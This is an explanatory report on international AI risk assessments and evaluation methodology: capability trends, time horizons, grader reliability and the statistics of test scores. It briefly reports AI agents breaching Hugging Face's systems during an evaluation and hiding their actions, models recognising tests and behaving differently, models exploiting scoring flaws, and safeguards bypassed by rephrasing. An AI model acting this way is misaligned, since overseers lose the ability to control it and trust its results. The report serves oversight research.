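# Measurement Tools and Institutions for Repeated International Assessments of AI Risk

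## What international AI assessments are and what they measure

An international AI assessment is a report in which experts from many countries weigh existing evidence and tell governments what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well protective measures work. The experts usually review findings from universities, companies and public agencies rather than run their own experiments. They judge how much trust each finding deserves and record where specialists agree and disagree. The assessments mainly cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding assistants that can do many tasks.

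The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) began after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers risks from the most capable AI systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel), a standing group of 40 experts, in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 that also covers farming, schooling, human rights and culture (UN Panel, 2026).

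The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes in nine countries and the European Union that develop common methods of testing AI. Its first guide for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026), covers the tests that assessments draw on, but the Network does not write assessments itself.

Bengio and colleagues' chapter on cyberattacks illustrates how experts weigh evidence. They use attack counts that others had already published to record whether each of several kinds of attack became more common between 2024 and 2025, then add their own judgement of how far AI contributed. They think AI very likely contributed to phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and deepfakes, because AI systems are clearly capable of the task and several sources report attackers using them. They judge AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords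 to be limited, although the numbers rose there too. One source counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than in the year before.

An international AI assessment can draw on the work of testers, auditors and regulators, but it has a different purpose and is not binding. A tester might give a chatbot 500 chemistry questions and report that it got 430 right. An auditor asks whether a company or its system conforms to a standard, for example whether the company ran the safety checks required by its own policy. A regulator makes or enforces binding rules, such as the European Union's coming requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents.

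International AI assessments also avoid giving advice, at least on paper. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the tension behind such wording: governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. Avoiding advice is hard, and the UN Panel has given some. Its preliminary report includes the sentence "Proactive investment is needed" in discussing the languages and cultures that current systems leave out. The Panel also gave mild advice in a brief of November 2026, which held that a country's choice of technology should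 follow from the problem at hand, its resources and its priorities, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

### Five things to measure

Governments usually want to know how risky AI is. Nobody can measure that directly, so the experts assessing it have to combine answers to five narrower questions: what models can do, what they tend to do, how well safeguards work, how widely people use the systems, and what harm has already occurred.

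A chatbot's capabilities are the things it can do, such as solving a student's physics problem. Researchers measure capability with large sets of tasks, and scores have risen fast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and around 95% by mid-2026, according to the UN Panel.

A model that can give the right answer may still not give it. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user who insists on the wrong date for a battle. Researchers call what a model tends to do its propensity, and they call this particular tendency sycophancy. In a much more serious case in the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The UN Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026),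 which announces a brief on the breach, warns that current training methods can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them, and that such agents may break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done. The breach proves that this can happen outside a laboratory, but nobody can work out from a single case how often other agents would do the same.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious software. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a teenager how to pick a neighbour's lock, and the teenager asks again, this time for a scene in a crime story. Whether the chatbot refuses again depends on how well its safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The strength of safeguards also depends on how a model is released.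 Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

The more people use AI, the more occasions there are for benefit and harm. Wrong chatbot answers about a rash, for example, become a public health matter when a large part of the population asks such questions. The UN Panel cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations relates to health or wellness, and puts weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The two totals count different things, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

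Assessments also cover harm that has already happened, such as a pensioner sending money to a fraudster who has cloned a grandchild's voice. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but they have little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Documented cases prove that a harm exists, but finding out whether it is growing also requires knowing how many victims never reported it and how much AI use lay behind the cases.

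### Why none of the five is the risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability that a criminal breaks into a company's network with the help of AI, for example, depends on several conditions. The model must be able to help, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The model must also comply with the request, and the safeguards around it must fail. Providers block the accounts of known attackers and run programs that detect requests for malicious software, but neither measure stops a criminal who uses an open-weight model offline. Criminals must also actually use the tool, and Bengio and colleagues report that some criminal and state-linked groups had done so by late 2025. Finally, the attack must get past defenders, who may have used the same kind of model to find and patch the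 vulnerability first.

Some invented numbers show how much the later links matter. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed without AI, which gives 20 break-ins. A new model doubles the success rate to 4% for anyone who gets its help, but safeguards turn away three criminals in four. Then 250 attempts succeed at 4% and 750 at 2%:

250 × 0.04 + 750 × 0.02 = 10 + 15 = 25 break-ins

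That is a quarter more than before the model existed, although the model doubles a criminal's chances of success. If all the criminals switch to an equally able model without safeguards, the figure is 40. If they stay with the first model and defenders use it too, halving both success rates, the figure is 12.5, which is lower than before the model existed. Model ability is the same in all three cases.

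This calculation still leaves out severity. Twenty-five break-ins at hospitals are a very different risk from twenty-five at small web shops. One way to combine probability and severity is to multiply probability by average loss, which gives an expected loss. But a government may reasonably worry more about one rare attack on a power grid than about many small thefts that cost the same in total.

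Recorded harm is not enough to determine the risk either. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI assistance or from better detection. Harms that have not yet happened leave no records.

A chain of events leading to harm can begin without a criminal, as in the Hugging Face case, where the AI agents carried out the breach themselves. Bengio, also a co-chair of the UN Panel, named three conditions that had come together: a misaligned goal, an environment that allowed the agents to pursue it, and the capability to do so, which is the only one of the three that a capability score measures.

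### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what it can do when someone tries to make it misbehave. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Most of the other terms describe ways that evaluation results can be misleading.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written driving test has good construct validity for knowledge of traffic rules but poor validity for driving skill. The Network therefore asks testers to define in advance what they want to measure and to justify their choice of tasks.

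Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts and tools or more computing time. Too little elicitation makes the score too low. The score comes out too high if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions whose results they report. The Network counts that among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Leading scores on GPQA Diamond are around 95%, which leaves little room to show that one model is better than another.

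Contamination means that the model's training data included the test questions or answers, so the score partly reflects memory. Bengio and colleagues write that most developers do not currently track or disclose contamination, and test makers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent it.

A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness. A model may detect cues that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Some models write in their working notes that they suspect a test. The Network warns that a model that writes no such remark may still have recognized the test.

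All of these contribute to the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in pre-release tests and how it behaves in real use. Tests often overstate how useful a system will be. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent wrote working code that people still had to put considerable effort into before a real project could use it, because the documentation, formatting and quality fell short. In cybersecurity, tests can also understate what a system can do. Outside groups have reportedly built extra software around some models and drawn more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had found. Because the gap can run in either direction, a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

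### The evidence dilemma

Governments often have to make decisions about AI before good evidence exists, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Companies face a similar problem. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI company Anthropic found no definitive evidence that the model had reached its threshold for dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could not rule out that further testing would find some, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. Anthropic accepted that these might be unnecessary because leaving out safeguards that were needed seemed worse.

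The two mistakes also differ in how easily they can be undone. A government can repeal a bad rule, though slowly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This is a fair argument for acting early on open-weight releases. The argument is weaker when a company keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw it.

The UN Panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and points to more realistic tests, research into the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release. Better evidence would narrow the choice but not settle how much evidence is enough, because that depends on how a society values safety against the benefits that caution delays. Experts can make clear how thin the evidence is on each point, so that a government knows which decisions it is making under uncertainty.

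### From a test to the follow-up

An assessment begins with testers, who run a model on benchmarks and record the scores and test conditions. Testers replace benchmarks once models score near the maximum, so analysts must link results from different tests to track change over the years. Other people collect data on incidents and use, which pre-release tests cannot provide. Experts weigh all this evidence and decide how confident to be in each conclusion.

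Their report has to reach governments in time to be useful. The UN Panel's next annual report, for example, is due for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. In the follow-up after publication, someone checks whether governments, companies or researchers acted on the findings, and whether the gaps named in one edition had closed by the next.

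## Why a single assessment is not enough

An assessment costs money and takes up the time of scarce experts, so a government might reasonably ask why one thorough report would not do. The argument for repeating it has four premises:

1. AI changes substantially in the time governments need to make a policy.
2. Governments need to know how fast it is changing to judge how much time they have, and that takes at least two comparable readings.
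3. Nobody can tell whether a policy worked without a reading from before it started.
4. Some early findings are wrong, and someone has to correct them.

### AI changes faster than policy

International policy is slow. The UN Panel took two years to set up, counting from the creation of the advisory body that recommended it, according to *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, UN University, in The Global Observatory, September 2025).

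Test scores can rise a lot in less time than that. According to the UN Panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at 131 days, a little over four months, since 2023. Over two years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 11, and one of four months multiplies it by 64.

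These figures come mostly from software tasks that a computer can score automatically, and the premise is weaker for other tasks. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that AI research requires. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

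*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader objection by comparing benchmark trends with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the trends imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI recorded and 41 times as long as Google recorded. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trends predict. Because it still grew, a government relying on it would need new readings, though perhaps less often.

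Nobody knows how fast some of AI's effects are changing. The UN Panel notes that the evidence on how AI affects culture and personal autonomy consists of snapshots, which do not show how those effects accumulate over time. They may not be changing quickly, but only repeated measurement could show that.

### How much time is left

Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI agents can complete a 40-hour programming task on their own, and the best agents can now complete five-hour tasks. Task length must double three times to reach 40 hours, which would take 21 months if the doubling time is seven months and 12 months if it is four. The government cannot tell from the five-hour measurement alone which of these to plan for.

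Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. A threefold rise in task length over 12 months is a doubling about every seven and a half months, or slightly faster, since the earlier figure was below 10 minutes.

Estimates of how fast AI capabilities are growing seem to be more reliable than estimates of their current level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tests, found a doubling time of about five months,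 close to METR's recent figure, but its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. An error that inflates every time horizon by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate, because it cancels out when analysts divide one time horizon by another.

The level still matters for planning. If the true time horizon is 2.3 times the reported one, the government in the example has about eight months less than it thinks when the horizon doubles every seven months, and about five months less when it doubles every four months.

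Two assessments also give only the average rate of progress between them. Bengio and colleagues say progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. We need at least three assessments to begin to tell which is happening.

### Whether a policy worked

Fournier-Tombs asks how anyone can tell whether AI policy is working without comparing risk levels from one year to the next. She wants the UN Panel to use a systematic approach that it can repeat each year. She also asks for "backward compatibility", meaning that even a broad first report should contain measurements that later reports can use to track progress. If one edition gives the number of voice-cloning scams per million phone users and the next gives only the total cost of AI fraud, a minister cannot compare the two figures.

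The Safety Report has already lost part of its series in this way. Its first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the second left these out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. A government that introduced an AI privacy rule in 2025 therefore can't use the two editions to compare the problem before and after the rule.

Researchers can sometimes judge a policy without an earlier assessment by comparing countries that have the policy with countries that do not. But as Fournier-Tombs points out, countries differ immensely in how much AI they use, how much risk they accept and which policies they already have. A difference between two countries may therefore have nothing to do with the policy being judged.

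Comparing one country's figures before and after a law is also not enough to show whether the law worked. Suppose a country records 1,000 AI scams in the year before a new law and 1,300 in the year after, while a similar neighbour without the law goes from 1,000 to 1,600. The law may have prevented about 300 scams, provided the two countries would otherwise have followed the same path and count scams in the same way. This comparison requires repeated measurements in both countries. Few such comparisons seem to exist for AI. The UN Panel, which has listed governance measures at company, national and international level, calls the evidence on their real-world effectiveness thin.

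### Correcting early findings

Even careful early measurements can change a lot, as METR's revisions show. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the ratio between them grew from 16 to 59. In March 2026, METR also fixed a mistake in its calculations. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

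The UN Panel accepts that in a field moving this fast any snapshot "requires a commitment to revision", but revision does not always mean a new edition. METR lists its corrections on a web page, and an assessment team could do the same. The need for revision is therefore a reason to keep someone responsible for the findings after publication, which is cheaper than rewriting the whole report.

### How fast a finding ages

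If a capability doubles at a constant rate, the factor by which an old finding is too low is:

factor = 2^(age of the finding ÷ doubling time)

Suppose an assessment is published three months after data collection ends, and the next edition comes out 12 months later. By then, the first edition's findings are 15 months old. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(15/7), or about 4.4, over that period. If it doubles every four months, the factor is 2^(15/4), or about 13. If the first edition found that the best agents could complete two-hour tasks, they would by then be able to complete tasks of almost nine hours in the first case and about 27 hours in the second.

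With an update every four months, the oldest reading is seven months old:

| When someone reads the finding | Its age | Too low by, if doubling takes 7 months | Too low by, if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Just before the next four-monthly update | 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| Just before the next annual edition | 15 months | 4.4 times | 13 times |

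The first two editions of the Safety Report came out about a year apart. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged that this gap was too long when they published the first of two shorter updates between those editions. More frequent updates would not shorten the three months of preparation, so faster drafting and review would also help.

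The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the true one may be getting shorter. Using only METR's data since 2024 gives 89 days. At three months per doubling, a finding 15 months old is too low by a factor of 32. In the autumn of 2026, METR also examined whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

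Progress also comes in jumps, as companies release new models. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought her forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than 12-fold range. At the longest time horizons, the uncertainty in a new measurement can therefore be as large as the error from letting a measurement go 15 months out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 2026 task set.

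A factor of 4.4 also does not mean that AI has become 4.4 times as able, let alone 4.4 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

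Many findings do not double. A score of 95% on a science test cannot quadruple, and a documented case of fraud remains on record. The calculation is a reason to distrust old figures for task length, but it does not justify updating them by multiplication.

### Why do this internationally

The UN Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to test the most capable models themselves. Model development is also concentrated. Of the notable AI models released in 2025, 59 came from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from all other countries combined. Testing also takes time. METR runs each task six times and needs at least one to two weeks per model, even with its tasks and software already in place. It would make little sense for every country to repeat that work when they could all use one good result.

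Countries with few testers still have knowledge to contribute. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The UN Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, using a mobile payment service and a local language, that testers in San Francisco might never think of.

Rival governments also have little reason to trust each other's statements about their own companies' models. Joint authorship may help. The Safety Report's advisory panel includes nominees from China, India and the European Union. The UN Panel has two members each from China and the United States, although the US government opposes it. Liu and Yuan (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, introduce the Safety Report's second edition in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* by asking whether we have become safer since last year. A minister in London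 or Delhi would want to know the same, and all of them would benefit from using the same figures.

Fournier-Tombs goes too far in calling global technical consensus a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI harms. Governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, before the Safety Report existed. Shared measurements probably matter more for later, more specific commitments, where each side wants to know whether the other is complying.

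An international assessment may be the main independent source of information on AI risk for countries without their own testers. The UN Panel gives its reports to all member states at the same time so that, according to the United Nations, they can take part in talks on AI regardless of their level of technological development. A small ministry may still lack the staff to act on a report.

### Objections to repeated assessments

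The most obvious objection to repeated assessments is their cost. Over 100 experts contributed to the second Safety Report, and collecting data from individual countries would add to the work. Fournier-Tombs warns that assessing each country takes a lot of UN resources, and that reports from national governments may arrive late or incomplete. These problems are a good reason to ask countries for only a few figures. They are a weaker reason not to repeat a global assessment, which mainly reviews research that others have already paid for.

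The reports may also duplicate one another. Before the current bodies existed, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues called for a single body with an annual report and an incident database in *The world needs a global AI observatory*, and named "multiple unconnected efforts" as the greatest risk. There are now two international assessments. The second Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN Panel, which reduces the overlap but leaves gaps in the Safety Report's own series.

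The Safety Report and the UN Panel's report are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers also sit on the Panel, and the Panel cites the Safety Report as a source.

Faster publication leaves less time for review. Outside specialists read early drafts of the Safety Report, and the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft. This process would be hard to repeat every four months. How much a shorter review matters depends on the finding. METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about a fifth too high, and METR corrected it within two weeks. That error is small compared with being too low by a factor of two or more. But a hasty mistake about whether AI helps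 beginners make biological weapons could mislead governments badly and might be hard to notice. It makes sense to update numbers quickly and leave such judgements to the full edition.

Some critics worry that governments will commission reports instead of acting. In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", as quoted in Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). With repeated assessments, a minister who wants to avoid a decision can cite the next edition as a reason to delay. Governments could make such delays harder by agreeing in advance which measurement results will lead to which actions. Famine monitoring works somewhat like this. It grades food insecurity on a five-level scale, and crossing a set level can trigger intervention in a country. Governments would have to choose the thresholds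 for AI themselves, since the experts have no mandate to prescribe policy.

Companies may also train their models to do well on a measure that governments watch closely, and models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring to get credit for work they have not done. METR has people check suspicious runs for this and has removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on. Preventing gaming conflicts with backward compatibility, because a test that stays the same is easier to compare across years but also easier to game. Testers can keep some tasks secret and unchanged while replacing others, and compare the trend with results from unrelated tests. The similar doubling times from METR and WeirdML are mildly reassuring, though companies could be training for both kinds of task.

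National bodies may well be sufficient for the United States, China or the United Kingdom, at least for decisions about models they can test at home, and they can work faster than an international panel. They do less for the 118 countries that, according to UN figures cited by the UN Panel, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. International work also relies heavily on national bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat and developed the free testing software that METR now uses. If the institute closed, the Safety Report and METR would both need a replacement.

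## How a test result is produced so that others can compare it

Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and publish different scores, because each chooses its own prompts, settings and marking scheme. Others can use a score only if they can find out what those choices were.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to such choices, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July. The Network built on the NIST draft, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the advice is right. Both guides deal with automated evaluations, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers. The NIST draft also covers how to analyse results, while the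 Network's guide does not cover how to interpret them.

For example, a health ministry might pay an outside tester to find out whether a chatbot can answer patients' questions about their medicines.

### From a question to a benchmark

The tester first has to ask what the ministry will do with the result. If the ministry is choosing between two chatbots, it needs them compared with each other, but if it is deciding whether to warn the public about one of them, it needs that chatbot compared with something else, such as a pharmacist. The test is worth paying for only if some result would change the ministry's next step. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the French institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, recommends asking which results would change that step.

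The tester next defines the construct, the exact thing that the test should measure. For the ministry, it could be the share of written questions about drug interactions that the chatbot answers in a way a pharmacist would accept. The tester should state what this leaves out, such as doses for children. The Network also wants testers to distinguish between component skills. If patients write in Kiswahili, a wrong answer may come from poor pharmacology or poor Kiswahili, and asking the same questions in English helps to tell which.

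The tester then looks for an existing benchmark and reads some of its questions rather than trusting the description. A collection of real patients' questions would measure the construct directly. A multiple-choice licensing exam for pharmacists is only related to it, since patients ask questions without listing possible answers. The tester should reject benchmarks that are saturated or so hard that every model fails, and be wary of those whose answers have been online for years. Preferably, pharmacists have taken the same test, because judging whether 60% is a good score requires a human score for comparison.

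A simple program can mark multiple-choice questions, but the Network warns that automation tends to lead testers to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what they wanted to know. The tester in the example therefore picks open questions, even though they are harder to mark.

### Same marking, different prompts

The tester now writes a protocol, which fixes the questions, the wording of the prompts, the settings and the grading. The Network says testers should always grade every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same grader, since otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect stricter grading. Whether they should also use the same prompts, it says, depends on what they want to learn.

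Suppose the tester asks chatbots A and B to answer in one sentence, and A gets 60% and B 50%. B works best when it can reason at length before it answers, which this prompt prevents. With a prompt that allows it, B gets 65% and A stays at 60%. If the ministry plans to use a form that allows only one-sentence answers, A is the better choice. But if it wants to know what the chatbots are able to do, the one-sentence prompt understated B's ability and reversed the ranking. Tests for dangerous abilities usually aim to measure what a chatbot is able to do, because a criminal will try other prompts if the first one fails.

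Separate prompts also have a drawback, because if a tester spends two weeks on B's prompt and an afternoon on A's, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. The Network asks testers to record every version they tried, including the ones they dropped, so that others can judge whether each model was tested fairly.

Giving every model the same settings can also make a comparison unfair. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Network members varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. One model's average score on a set of hacking puzzles fell by 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest. The other model's success rate did not change significantly, probably because other settings already limited its randomness. Testing both at the same high temperature would have put the first model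 at a disadvantage.

The Network suggests splitting the benchmark into three separate parts: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. This prevents prompts from being tuned on the questions used for the published score. On a 100-question benchmark, only 20 to 30 questions remain for that score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

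### Running the test and checking the marks

Before the full run, the tester does a small one and compares its scores with those the developer has published. A big gap may mean that the company hosting the model runs it in a compressed form, or that the tester's software has a bug. The tester also asks each question several times, because a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero.

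In the example, another AI model marks the answers against written criteria. To check this grader, pharmacists mark a sample of the same answers, ideally without seeing its marks. If the chatbot answers 60% of the questions correctly, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 15% of the wrong ones, the score is 66%, because 15% of the remaining 40 points is 6. A weaker chatbot that answers 30% correctly would score 40.5%. A lenient grader therefore raises both scores and narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 25.5. Adding more questions would not correct this.

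Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, compared an AI grader with human annotators who judged whether chatbots had responded safely. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. In the most common type of disagreement, the chatbot gave a warning and then harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the response because of the warning.

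Judging AI agents is harder because the grader has to follow a whole series of actions. Seah and colleagues found that one grader disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% of cases and another in 23–41%, depending on the language. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask for details. The annotators counted that as a failure, but some graders passed it because the agent had not finished. In most languages the graders were too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators, so testers cannot apply the same correction to every language.

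Human marks are not a perfect standard either. Some of the annotators working with Vij and colleagues changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. A tester can have two people mark each answer in the sample and report how often they agree, which shows how much agreement one could expect from any grader.

The last step before reporting is to check the test itself for faults, mainly by reading transcripts of failed attempts. In one of the hacking puzzles that Seah and colleagues used, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. Another puzzle needed a download that worked in an ordinary browser but not in the test environment, and both agents failed it all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such technical faults in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could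 still have solved these puzzles in other ways, so it is unclear how many of the failures the faults caused.

Faults can also raise a score. A model may find a solution file left in the test environment, or look up the benchmark's answers online. The Network recommends scanning transcripts for cheating and cutting off internet access when the task does not need it.

### How precise a score is

Imagine that the chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right. If the questions are a random sample of those that patients ask, a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary for this reason:

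standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a test score is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 60 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here 9.6 points, contains the true value about 95% of the time. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

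| Questions behind the published score | Standard error | 95% interval around a score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 41% to 79% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |
| 250 | 3.1 points | 54% to 66% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57% to 63% |

The first row shows the case where a tester uses three quarters of a 100-question benchmark for tuning, which leaves 25 questions, too few for almost any decision.

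Repeating a test with the same questions removes only some of the uncertainty about how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's separate document on benchmark statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent, and the two need different calculations. Suppose the chatbot always gets 40 of the 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its average is 60%. On these 100 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points for one run and 1.0 for the average of ten. For the wider class of patients' questions, it is 4.9 points for one run and 3.9 for the average of ten. More runs cannot bring it below 3.7, because they all use the same 100 questions.

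In the hacking tests by Seah and colleagues, uncertainty likewise fell over the first five attempts per puzzle and then levelled off. NIST recommends a more elaborate statistical model, which it tried on the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. This method often measures uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods and also estimates how hard each question is.

The tester must also say how several attempts are combined into one score. With ten attempts per question, the average in the example is 60%. If a question counts as solved when any of the ten attempts is right, the chatbot gets credit for nearly all of the 40 uncertain questions, and the same transcripts give a score of 80%. The second method makes sense for hacking, where an attacker may need to succeed only once, but it would be a bad way to judge medical advice. One agent in the joint exercise solved 45 of 79 puzzles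 on some attempts but not on others, so the choice of method matters in practice.

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. A chatbot that always gets the same 60 out of 100 questions right has the same average as one with a 60% chance on every question, but a pharmacist could learn to work around the first one's errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for measuring reliability as well as accuracy.

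### Comparing two models

Two models are easier to compare if they answer the same questions. Say A gets 60% and B gets 70%, each on its own set of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.067, or 6.7 points

The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −3 to 23 points, so A might really be the better model.

Now let both answer the same 100 questions. Both get 55 right, only B gets another 15 right, only A gets another 5 right, and both get 25 wrong. The scores are again 60% and 70%. But on 80 questions the models did equally well, and only the other 20 can tell them apart. Counting each question as +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.10 and the standard error is:

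√((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) ÷ 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 points

The interval now runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points, which is reasonable evidence that B is better. With separate sets, the tester would need about 237 questions per model to be equally precise.

Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A draw of easy questions raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. If the models' results on each question were uncorrelated, a shared set would be no more precise than separate ones. The calculation requires both models' results on every question, so if an institute publishes only an overall score such as "60%", others cannot compare a later model in this way.

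### The joint exercises

Network members ran joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published a third in July 2025. They wanted to learn about methods more than to rank models.

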